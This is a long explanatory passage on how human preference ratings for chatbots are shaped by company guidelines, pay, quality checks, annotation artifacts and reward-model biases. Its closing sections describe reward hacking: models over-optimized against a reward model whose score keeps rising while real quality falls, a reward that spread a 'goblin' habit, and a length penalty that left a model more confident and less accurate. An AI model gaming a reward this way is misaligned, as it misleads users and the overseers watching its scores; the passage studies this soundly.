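Raters also learn from the examples that instructions usually include. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks with test questions written by paid workers. The instructions contained about eight examples on average, and about 73% of the examples in a typical benchmark shared one wording pattern. The same pattern appeared in about 61% of the questions the workers wrote.

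In a set of questions about how long events last, every example in the instructions used "how long", as did 87.6% of the questions collected, though workers could have asked about duration in many other ways. For two of the benchmarks, the main pattern was much rarer in questions collected without examples than in those collected with them, which is good evidence that the examples caused the repetition. Adding more examples didn't necessarily help, since several of the datasets in which workers amplified the pattern had relatively many examples.

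The repetition can also make a model look more capable than it is. On one benchmark, a model trained only on questions with the common pattern scored 75.7 on test questions that shared it and 31.8 on the rest. Most test questions had the pattern, so the overall score obscured the model's poor performance on the others.

Parmar and colleagues studied people writing questions, not choosing between answers, so their percentages don't carry over directly to preference labels. Writing questions is closer to Katya's job of writing prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria. The patterns are annotation artifacts, which come from how the data was produced and not from the task itself. Nobody needed a motive to create them, but someone who has one can use examples to steer raters, especially if each example comes with the correct verdict.

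### What companies have told their raters

xAI gave its raters examples of this kind. Business Insider obtained a document that new raters, whom xAI calls tutors, had to review, and current employees said that xAI was still using it in early 2025. The document has ten principles for rating Grok's answers, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge", and tells tutors to look out for "woke ideology". It classes sample answers either as shining examples or as violations.

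One sample question was whether racism against white people is possible, and the sample answer was yes, followed by a qualification about historical power imbalances. xAI classed the answer as a violation because the "however" weakened what should have been "a hard yes". It also rejected an answer about the US border that listed government measures but left out the government's critics, and approved an answer that called the "one-drop rule" of racial classification antiquated. A tutor who preferred the qualified answer about racism would have known that xAI wanted it labelled a violation.

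Four workers thought the training heavily favored right-wing beliefs, although one with experience elsewhere in the industry called it "very normal work". Otto Kässi, a former University of Oxford researcher who has studied data labeling, saw the approach as a way to set Grok apart from competing chatbots. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said other companies have a different incentive, to keep their chatbots acceptable to advertisers. Guidelines that seem politically neutral can therefore also serve a company's interests.

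Meta's guidance set a minimum standard. According to an August 2025 Reuters report carried by Global News, Meta had more than 200 pages of rules on what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. The document said that acceptable outputs weren't necessarily ideal or even preferable. It allowed a chatbot to describe a child in terms of their attractiveness but limited more sexual language. Many contractors would presumably have found such an answer unacceptable, but they had to apply Meta's standard.

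The evidence about Apple is more disputed. Politico reported that Apple had changed its guidelines for raters at TransPerfect, a contractor, after Donald Trump's election. According to Particle News's summary of the report, the March 2025 version added vaccines and elections to the sensitive topics and dropped sections on intolerance and systemic racism. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* reports Apple's denial, and AppleInsider argues that the guidelines had changed but the policy hadn't. TransPerfect said it had received more than 70 routine updates in a year, or roughly one every five days. Some update was therefore bound to come soon after any political event, so the timing is weak evidence that the election prompted the changes.

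Another reported change added a category called "Apple Brand Impacts", under which raters treat questions about Apple, its executives and its reputation as sensitive. Apple has a clear interest in how these questions are answered, regardless of when the change was made. But raters could be expected only to take extra care with them, not to favor flattering answers.

### Google's rule against skipping

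Some instructions determine whether a rater answers at all. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. Google's contractors had a similar rule until December 2024, when Google told GlobalLogic to end it, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. The new guidance read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note what they didn't. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if the prompt contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

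Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialized cardiology question, which a rater without a scientific background could previously have skipped. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to "someone better".

Suppose raters see 100 pairs of answers about cardiology. Under the old rule, 80 people skip and 20 with medical training choose the more accurate answer 90% of the time. Under the new rule, the other 80 choose the better-formatted answer, which is the more accurate one in only 40% of pairs. The project now has five times as many labels, but support for the accurate answer has fallen from 90% to 50%. The notes could prevent this if someone used them to separate judgments of content from judgments of format. (Some payment schemes do the opposite and reward raters for skipping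 what they can't judge.)

Google replied that raters also assess style and format, which don't require medical knowledge. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. It gave the Guardian much the same answer in 2025, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. If that's true, the medical labels in the example wouldn't train Gemini. They could still matter, since a company that measures quality this way may use the results to decide which version to release.

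### Who decides when there is a rubric

A rubric goes further than ordinary guidelines because it can also fix how much each criterion counts. A simple rubric for the panicking presenter might have three criteria:

score = w₁ × (acknowledges the stress) + w₂ × (suggests something to do tonight) + w₃ × (stays under 50 words)

Each bracket is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the points available. If the warm answer meets the first two criteria and the blunt answer meets the last two, the warm answer wins 5 to 3 with weights of 3, 2 and 1, but loses 3 to 5 with weights of 1, 2 and 3. The raters check the same boxes both times, so the rubric's author decides the winner by choosing the weights. The formula doesn't include the raters' overall preference, even if 70% of them prefer the warm answer.

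The criteria can also reflect a company's values. CBS News notes that developers write detailed manuals of their preferred ethical stances, which human reviewers or AI systems use as a rubric.

Rubrics also resemble the first method in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, in which people identified features and a formula produced the verdict. If their result applies to chatbots, a rubric that deducts points for prohibited features would produce harsher scores than the same people would give when judging the whole answer. Balagopalan and colleagues didn't test such rubrics, and a criterion that rewards a good feature could raise scores instead.

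### When the rules are defensible

There is a good case for detailed rules, because without them each rater applies their own standard and a model trained on the results learns a mixture that nobody chose. Röttger and colleagues point out that social media companies need labels that match their content policies, even on subjects as contested as hate speech. With a written rule, disagreement between raters is useful because it means that someone made a mistake or that the rule is unclear. People outside the company can also read the rule and object to it.

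A lab is also responsible for its product. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, customers will blame the lab and not its contractors, so it is reasonable for the lab to decide what counts as dangerous. Coyne calls this extension, in which raters stand in for the designers. On this view, xAI may decide how Grok talks about politics, just as a newspaper may choose its editorial line.

But outsiders can only challenge a rule they can see, and the public learned about the xAI, Meta, Apple and Google guidelines from journalists. Even a published rule may be hard to connect to the labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they applied, so nobody can later tell which labels depended on a particular guideline. Rubrics make this easier to trace if the aggregator keeps the result for each criterion. A rule also can't make labels reliable if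 applying it requires knowledge the raters don't have, as in the cardiology example.

The defence is weakest when a company describes the labels as human preferences. xAI has the right to choose Grok's unqualified answer about racism. But if it trained tutors with its document and then announced that people preferred that answer, the tutors' ratings would mostly measure how well they had learned the document, so the announcement wouldn't be true. Ouyang and colleagues avoid this mistake by describing their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to human values in general, though that qualification is easy to lose once the labels are turned into a score.

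A lab could check how much its guidelines affect its results by having some raters label the same items without them and publishing both sets of results. Röttger and colleagues found a large difference with only 60 people and 200 posts.

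## Pay, deadlines and checks on effort

Raters decide how closely to read each answer, and pay per label rewards them for reading less. In the earlier example, the skimmer earned $39 an hour and the careful rater earned $16.

Hourly pay removes that reward, but a time limit can have a similar effect. Two answers of 600 words each take about five minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a ten-minute limit leaves five minutes for checking facts. Cutting the limit to six minutes leaves only one. Raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, told the Guardian in 2025 that time limits put them under pressure. Monitoring software like the program on Katya's computer can record how long a rater has a task open, but not whether she reads the answers.

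Some crowd workers report honestly even when lying would earn them more. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2016) describes a test in which 175 workers on Mechanical Turk rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each received 25 cents plus 25 cents per point reported, and knew that nobody could check. Honest reports would average about 3.5. The actual average was 3.91, which is what would happen if about one worker in six always claimed a six and the rest told the truth. When another 232 workers reported 30 rolls each, which makes cheating easier to detect, the average was 3.57, and only three workers averaged significantly above 3.5.

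Most of these workers didn't lie much for a few cents. But skimming is easier to excuse than lying, especially under a deadline the rater didn't choose.

### Paying more and paying for quality

Paying raters more is the simplest remedy, but it may not make their work more accurate. In 2009, Mason and Watts paid online workers to put shuffled traffic-camera photos back in order. The photos were taken two seconds apart and there were three levels of pay, according to a Pennsylvania Gazette report on a talk by Watts. Better-paid workers sorted more photos, but no more accurately. Mason and Watts thought this was because people who earned more also believed their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. Workers on a quota did better work for less money than workers on an equivalent piece rate.

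Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), by contrast, found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that a bonus can improve work. They planted 20 spelling errors in an article and asked 1,000 workers to find them for a base payment of 50 cents. Some workers received nothing more, some received an extra dollar however well they did, and some received the dollar only if they found at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found. Under ordinary conditions, each of the two groups with a bonus found about 1.3 more errors on average than the group without one. Only about 47% of the workers offered the conditional bonus earned it, so their total pay averaged $0.97, compared with $1.50 for those guaranteed the bonus.

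It is odd that the unconditional dollar worked at all, since workers had already secured it. The explanation seems to be that they hadn't. Clients on Mechanical Turk can reject work and pay nothing, which also damages the worker's record. The researchers promised half of the participants that finding a single error would be enough to get paid. In the group without a bonus, workers with this promise found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it. Ho and colleagues therefore describe a worker who picks a quality level q to maximize

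U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base payment, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost of the effort. The two probabilities are the worker's guesses about what the client will accept. A raise increases effort if workers think they might lose the money if their work is poor. This could explain the conflict with Mason and Watts, whose instructions may have made it clearer what workers had to do to get paid.

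The bonus also has to be large enough to notice. A five-cent bonus for finding 75% of the errors had little or no effect. Across all the amounts tested, from nothing to a dollar, each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more errors found.

Even a large bonus works only if extra effort improves the result. Ho and colleagues found that a bonus helped workers spot differences between pairs of images but made no significant difference overall when they transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the handwritten words right, which left little room for improvement. They got 75.4% of the spoken words right, but those who spent longer did no better, so they were probably limited by what they could make out. These comparisons cover four tasks and use time as a measure of effort, but the pattern is plausible.

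Some chatbot-rating tasks benefit from more effort, and others don't. More time helps a rater find a false claim in a long answer, but it won't teach a rater without medical training to judge answers about cardiology. Ho and colleagues suggest a small pilot with fixed pay to see whether people who take longer do better work. Vaughan, who worked on the experiments, reports that the team often guessed wrong about which tasks would benefit from more effort. However, the pilot is awkward to run for preference labels because the company needs to know which labels are good.

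### What the company sees and what the rater chooses

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues apply principal–agent theory to this problem. The company announces how it will check the work and what it will pay. The rater then chooses e, the share of comparisons to judge carefully, and labels the rest at random. The company can't see e, so it checks n of the labels and pays according to the result. The rater tries to maximize the value of the pay minus the burden of the effort, while the company tries to maximize the value of the data minus the pay.

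The usual check is to have an expert judge the same pair and see whether the labels match. If a careful rater would choose the warm answer with probability p and the expert would choose it with probability s, the chance of a match is

P(match) = ½ + 2e × (p − ½) × (s − ½)

In the case of the panicking presenter, 70% of people favor warmth, so a perfectly careful rater matches an equally careful expert only 58% of the time. A rater who flips a coin every time matches the expert 50% of the time. To distinguish a fully careful rater from one who flips a coin on a fifth of the items, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, the company would need roughly 10,000 checks on pairs like this one. It would need about 190 on pairs where 95% of people agree.

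Real datasets contain a mixture of close and clear comparisons. For three of the four datasets they examined, Liu and colleagues estimate that a company would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater, even with an ideal test based on how the whole population would vote. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the company could be paying experts to redo a large part of the work. It could hire the experts to do the labeling instead, but their work would also need checking.

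Liu and colleagues propose showing raters some pairs twice, because a careful rater should usually repeat an answer even if the expert would disagree with it. The probability of giving the same answer twice is ½ + ½(1 − δ)e, where e is the share of items the rater judges carefully and δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.02, the value in their simulations, a fully careful rater repeats an answer 99% of the time, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the items does so 89% of the time. About 50 repeated pairs would be enough to tell these two raters apart. In the simulations, this method has the largest advantage over expert checks when opinion is almost evenly divided.

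Repeating pairs is a weak check because careless raters may not choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice every time and score 100%, slightly better than the careful rater. Repeated pairs can therefore remove random error while leaving a consistent bias in place.

### Why more checks help so slowly

A company can turn any of these checks into a bonus by paying a base wage plus a fixed sum to anyone who passes enough of them. If a rater's effort stayed fixed above the pass mark, adding checks would make the bonus fairer, because the chance of missing it through bad luck would fall exponentially with the number of checks. But raters know the rules before they choose their effort, and a longer test measures effort more precisely, which lets them aim closer to the pass mark.

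Suppose a rater must get 80% of the checked items right to receive a $50 bonus, and each extra percentage point of accuracy costs them $1 worth of effort. Assume also that test scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.4/√n. The rater's best choices are then as follows:

| Checked items | Accuracy the rater chooses | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance if accuracy stayed at 90.8% |
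|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 87.2% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 84.3% | 1.6% | below 0.0001% |

The company checks 16 times as many items and gets less accurate work. It can raise the pass mark to correct this, but the rater will then aim for accuracy just above the new mark and still run some risk of failing.

It takes three steps to work out how fast that risk falls. Let x be the rater's margin above the pass mark, in standard deviations of the test score.

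1. A little more effort raises the chance of passing in proportion to √n × φ(x), where φ is the height of the normal bell curve. The √n appears because the same gain in accuracy moves a more precise score by more standard deviations.
2. The rater stops when this benefit equals the cost of the effort. That cost doesn't depend on n, so φ(x) has to shrink like 1/√n. Since φ(x) falls like exp(−x²/2), the margin x grows only like √(log n).
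3. For large x, the chance of failing is about φ(x)/x, which is proportional to 1/√(n log n).

The company pays for this risk, because people who dislike uncertainty want extra money for a bonus they might miss through bad luck. Its loss relative to a company that could see effort directly therefore shrinks at the same slow rate. Going from 100 to 400 checks reduces it by a factor of only about 2.3. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves this result for checks with a yes-or-no outcome. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends it to a much wider class of tests.

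If there is no pass mark and pay rises by the same amount with every check passed, there is no point beyond which more effort stops being worthwhile. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so four times as many checks cut it to a quarter. In the model in *How Humans Help LLMs*, no contract can improve on that rate. These results hold for large n and don't show which contract is cheaper for a particular project, but linear pay also reduced the loss faster in the simulations.

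Raters might also work harder if they don't know the exact pass mark. Ho and colleagues told some proofreaders that they would earn a bonus for finding five errors, and others that they had to find 25% of the errors found by other workers. The text had 20 errors, so the second target could never be more than five. The second group still found 1.9 more errors on average, perhaps because they didn't know how many would be enough. A vendor could use an uncertain pass mark to discourage raters from doing just enough to pass, but raters would then be unsure how to earn their pay.

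### What gold questions can catch

Many companies use gold questions, which are test items with known answers mixed into the ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for them. The answer has to be clear, because in a close comparison a rater could honestly prefer the option marked wrong. The item also has to look like the rest of the work, or raters will be careful only when they recognize a test.

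To find such items, they had a reward model predict which answer people would prefer and kept the pairs where it was most confident. In most of the six datasets they tried, its predictions matched the human label on more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions and having experts review the selection.

They also tested the method on 90 raters recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research participants. Some gold questions were ordinary-looking pairs that the reward model had selected. Others contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option, which is a common attention check in surveys. The researchers then compared accuracy on the remaining items between raters who got every gold question right and raters who missed at least one. The difference was larger with the ordinary-looking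 questions. This is good evidence that these questions are better at identifying accurate raters. It is weaker evidence that they make anyone work harder, since raters who passed may have been more careful to begin with.

Gold questions also measure less when the correct choice is obvious. If one response is polite and complete and the other is a fragment, a rater can choose correctly in a few seconds. That rater may pass every test and still skim the close comparisons, where careful reading matters most. Harder gold questions would catch more skimming but would also penalize people who honestly disagree with the reviewer.

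A small set of gold questions can also leak. Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that using too few makes the system easier to attack. Vaughan describes a survey of 10,354 Mechanical Turk workers in which about 13% were in contact with at least one other worker, mostly through online forums. Workers used these forums for legitimate purposes such as finding good tasks and avoiding bad clients, but they could use the same contacts to share test answers.

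### Spam and raters who ask a chatbot

Large vendors have faced much cruder problems than skimming. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported that internal documents from Scale AI's work for Google described spam from unqualified contributors. Scale replied that it had removed the spam before delivery. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the labeling platform Outlier and complained about people who "tried to cheat and scam the system".

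Scale's reply is plausible about obvious spam, since a vendor has a strong reason to remove work that a customer would notice. It is less reassuring about preference labels, which look the same whether or not the rater read anything. Removing spam also doesn't mean the remaining contributors are qualified.

Raters can now avoid reading the answers by pasting both into a chatbot and copying its verdict. For someone paid per label, this can be as profitable as skimming, and the checks described above would have trouble detecting it. Liu, Cai and colleagues select gold questions that are easy for an AI model, so another AI model will probably get most of them right. Repeated pairs won't help much either if the chatbot gives the same verdict both times. The label also contains no text that an investigator could examine for signs of AI writing, so it is hard to estimate how common the practice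 is.

The resulting labels aren't necessarily worse than human ones, but a lab that wanted an AI's opinion could have bought it far more cheaply without the vendor. The substitution does more damage when the lab uses people to check an automatic grader. Raters who consult a model similar to the grader will tend to confirm its mistakes, and the lab will take this as evidence that people agree with the grader.

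### Raters under strain

Exhausted raters may make more random errors, and strain could also push their choices in a consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people working under sustained distress may come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings at once and leave practical advice for later. A rater who had spent weeks reading about abuse or self-harm might favor the warm answer to the panicking presenter more strongly than when they started.

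They express the effect on the data as

observed support = p + f × d

where p is the support an answer would have had without the strain, f is the share of labels that strained raters produce and d is how far strain shifts those raters' choices. If f is 20% and d is 15 percentage points, support for an evenly matched answer rises from 50% to 53%. That creates a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.12. Training can magnify even a gap this small. With the weak penalty of β = 0.1 used in the earlier example, the ideal trained model would give the validating answer about 3.3 times as often as the alternative, when it should give them equally often. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of f and d for illustration, and the real ones are unknown.

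Hiring more people under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. It would also add less information than hiring the same number of independent raters, because raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may shift together. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the size of the bias harder to estimate, though it doesn't make the bias larger. Comparing raters with their colleagues won't reveal the shift if their colleagues have shifted in the same way.

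The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people view large volumes of violent and abusive material with little support. Preference raters sometimes see similar material, and some may move between the two kinds of work, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about preference rating is limited. Their paper is a plan for testing the idea and reports no results.

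The most direct of its five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with the amount of distressing material they have seen. Only companies with records of individual raters can check this. The proposed pilot instead compares three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, on 200 prompts, half of them about trauma or loneliness. It would measure whether preference training makes the model more validating in those conversations than in neutral ones. But OpenAI's GPT-4o, not human raters, supplied the ratings for the new comparisons used in that training. The pilot could therefore show that the measurements work, or that one AI model passes its style on to another, but not that strain among raters made the model more validating. Deliberately training a chatbot to be comforting would also produce much the same pattern.

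Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest controlled studies that compare people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, though these could harm participants and would need ethical review. A vendor could get some evidence without adding stress by comparing each rater's choices early and late in a session, adjusting for changes in topic and instructions. Stable choices would count against the hypothesis. If the choices drifted, the likely remedies would be longer breaks and less exposure to distressing material. Both would cost the vendor money, even though the labels it already sells may pass every check the lab has asked for.

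## Shortcuts in the labels and what reward models learn from them

When raters and data writers are rushed, raters look for quick ways to decide and writers reuse the first phrasing that comes to mind. Both habits create annotation artifacts, which are patterns that predict the labels but have nothing to do with the task. A model trained on the data will learn these patterns along with the relevant ones. Researchers documented this in datasets for much simpler problems several years before ChatGPT.

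### Answering from half the question

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build two large datasets for it, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave crowdworkers a sentence and asked them to write one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model then had to classify each pair of sentences as one of these three kinds.

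In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sentences workers wrote, without the sentences the workers were responding to. The classifier scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored about 35%.

The workers' writing habits revealed the labels. When they needed a false sentence, they often used a negation, so words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of a contradiction. "Cat" became one too, probably because many of the photos behind the original sentences showed dogs. True sentences tended to be short and general, with "animal" in place of "dog". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, whose example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

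These patterns had made models look better than they were. Three leading models of the time scored 85% to 87% on SNLI overall, but only 69% to 73% on the questions that the classifier had got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting the easy questions isn't a reliable fix. If a researcher removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two answers.

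They suggest that workers adopted these habits to write quickly, which would make the artifacts partly a result of incentives. However, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found similar patterns in a medical dataset written by physicians, who produced contradictions by negating the original or saying that the patient was healthy. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found artifacts in sentences written by AI models, which are not paid. Being asked for a false sentence may be enough to make most writers think of "not". But neither result rules out the crowdworkers' incentives as a cause, because physicians can also be short of time and AI models may have learned the habits from human text.

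### Learning to recognize the writer

A dataset can also reflect the habits of individual writers. The 5,457 science questions in OpenBookQA were written by 84 workers, one of whom wrote 24% of them. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports that a model's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 52.2% to 56.4% when it was given the writer's ID along with each question. Accuracy also rose from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI and by 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA, though the CommonsenseQA gain could have been chance.

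Models could also work out who had written a question from the text alone. For the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, they achieved F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91. (F1 combines how many of a writer's questions the model finds with how often it is right when it names that writer, and 1 is perfect.)

When Geva and colleagues left the questions of groups of five OpenBookQA writers out of training, models were 12 to 23 percentage points less accurate on those questions than on a random selection. To check whether those writers had simply asked harder questions, the researchers took the most productive writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA and moved a small share of each writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, which suggests that the model had needed to learn the writer's language. MultiNLI, with 380 writers and about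 400,000 examples, showed little of this effect.

A preference label contains none of the rater's writing, so a reward model can't recognize raters by how they write unless they also wrote the prompts. It can still learn the tastes of a few raters who produce many of the labels. A vendor that gives most of its work to its fastest raters may be selling the opinions of a small group, and testing the model on more labels from that group won't reveal this. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on data from people who didn't contribute to the training set.

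### Lists, confidence and favorite words

Artifacts in preference data appear in which answers get chosen. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) identified how paired answers differ in seven datasets and estimated how each difference affects an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant. In votes from Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised that chance by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points.

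Some of these patterns are misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even when someone asks about it.

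Confidence is a more dangerous shortcut because it can hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed chatbots to answer cautiously or confidently. Crowdworkers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

| How the chatbot answered | Crowdworkers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
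|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normally | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| With authority | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers had the most errors but looked the most reliable. A separate group of workers rated overall quality, and their ratings correlated strongly with how assertive an answer seemed (0.68). The researchers acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased, but a gap this large is hard to explain by a few disputed facts.

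The crowdworkers were not clicking at random either. In an earlier part of the study, they gave answers that belonged to a different question a lower rating more than 97% of the time. But noticing such an answer takes seconds, while checking facts can take minutes, and the workers earned 60 pence per pair however long they took.

People also have a much weaker preference for certain single words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked two versions of Meta's Llama model to continue scientific abstracts. The version that had gone through preference training and other later training used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the version without that training. "Underscore" rose from 4 to 125. They then recruited 400 people from countries where labs often find raters, including some in Africa and Asia, and showed them pairs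 of abstracts with similar content and length. People chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

The preference didn't extend to every such word. When the wordier version contained "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because the word stood out. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, suggested a similar reaction to "delve", which many people already associated with AI. If so, raters can come to dislike a habit that earlier labels encouraged.

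### Changing one feature at a time

An answer with a list may also be better organized, and a longer one may contain more information. To separate a feature from what usually comes with it, researchers need pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, using 100 questions for each.

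The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite one of its own answers to add the feature, for example by making it longer. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Any side effects of rewriting, such as smoother grammar, should therefore appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers themselves judged the vagueness pairs because these needed expert knowledge.

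Four reward models scored the same pairs of answers. On average, they favored the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. They favored the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. They favored the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. On the jargon and vagueness pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, slightly worse than chance. Across all five features, the average disagreement was 39.4%.

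All four reward models were trained on the same collection of comparisons, of which Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The training labels therefore slightly favored jargon, while people who saw jargon on its own mostly rejected it. Perhaps jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the vocabulary. The same pattern would appear if raters had taken jargon as a quick sign of expertise.

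To correct the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples for each feature, and in most cases every example was one of these altered pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often people and reward models chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

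Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Disagreement over length fell by only 3 points, well within the margin of error. Disagreement over structure and sycophancy rose by 4 or 5 points, also within that margin, as the correction pushed the reward models away from features they hadn't overvalued. The same AI model wrote both the corrective examples and the test pairs, using the same kind of rewriting instructions, so the gains could be smaller on ordinary answers.

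### How optimization enlarges a small bias

With the weak penalty of β = 0.1 from the earlier examples, even a 52.4% preference would lead the ideal trained model to give the answer with the favored words 2.6 times as often as an otherwise equal one. For a 65.5% preference, the ratio is about 600 to 1.

Training also isn't limited to the answers that raters saw. If the reward model gives too many points for length, the chatbot can keep earning more by writing longer answers than any in the dataset. A small model shows what happens. Suppose answers vary independently in substance, s, and length, l, each measured in standard deviations from the chatbot's average before training. Readers value substance and dislike answers that are unusually long or short, so an answer is really worth s − l². The reward model has learned s + 0.5l instead. If both features follow a normal distribution, training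 raises average substance by 1/β and average length by 0.5/β, with these results:

| Penalty β | Change in reward model's score | Change in length | Change in real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | +2.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.25 | +5 | +2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | +6.25 | +2.5 | −1.25 |

Training helps at first because the reward model mostly rewards substance. As the penalty weakens, the harm from length grows faster than the benefit from substance. The score rises throughout, so someone watching only the score would see steady progress.

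Researchers call this over-optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarizes experiments by Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimization predictably widened the gap between a reward model's score and true quality, until quality fell while the score kept rising. Direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, degrades in a similar way. Collecting more of the same data may not help either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which bias amplification depended on model size and training time, and didn't fall steadily as datasets grew.

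From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

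The habit also spread to responses without that personality, and many of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained the words. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. OpenAI doesn't say that the reward came from human labels, so the case is evidence about optimization, not about raters.

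### Fixing one bias can feed another

The obvious remedy for answers that are too long is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) while training a small Llama model. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens (words or parts of words) to 170 and scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a team whose task was to shorten answers could have reported success.

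But the model's average stated confidence had risen from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions had fallen from 56% to 41%. Neither changed when the researchers trained the model without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. Their explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and that reward models already tend to favor answers that sound sure. Answers that sounded sure also misled Hosking's crowdworkers.

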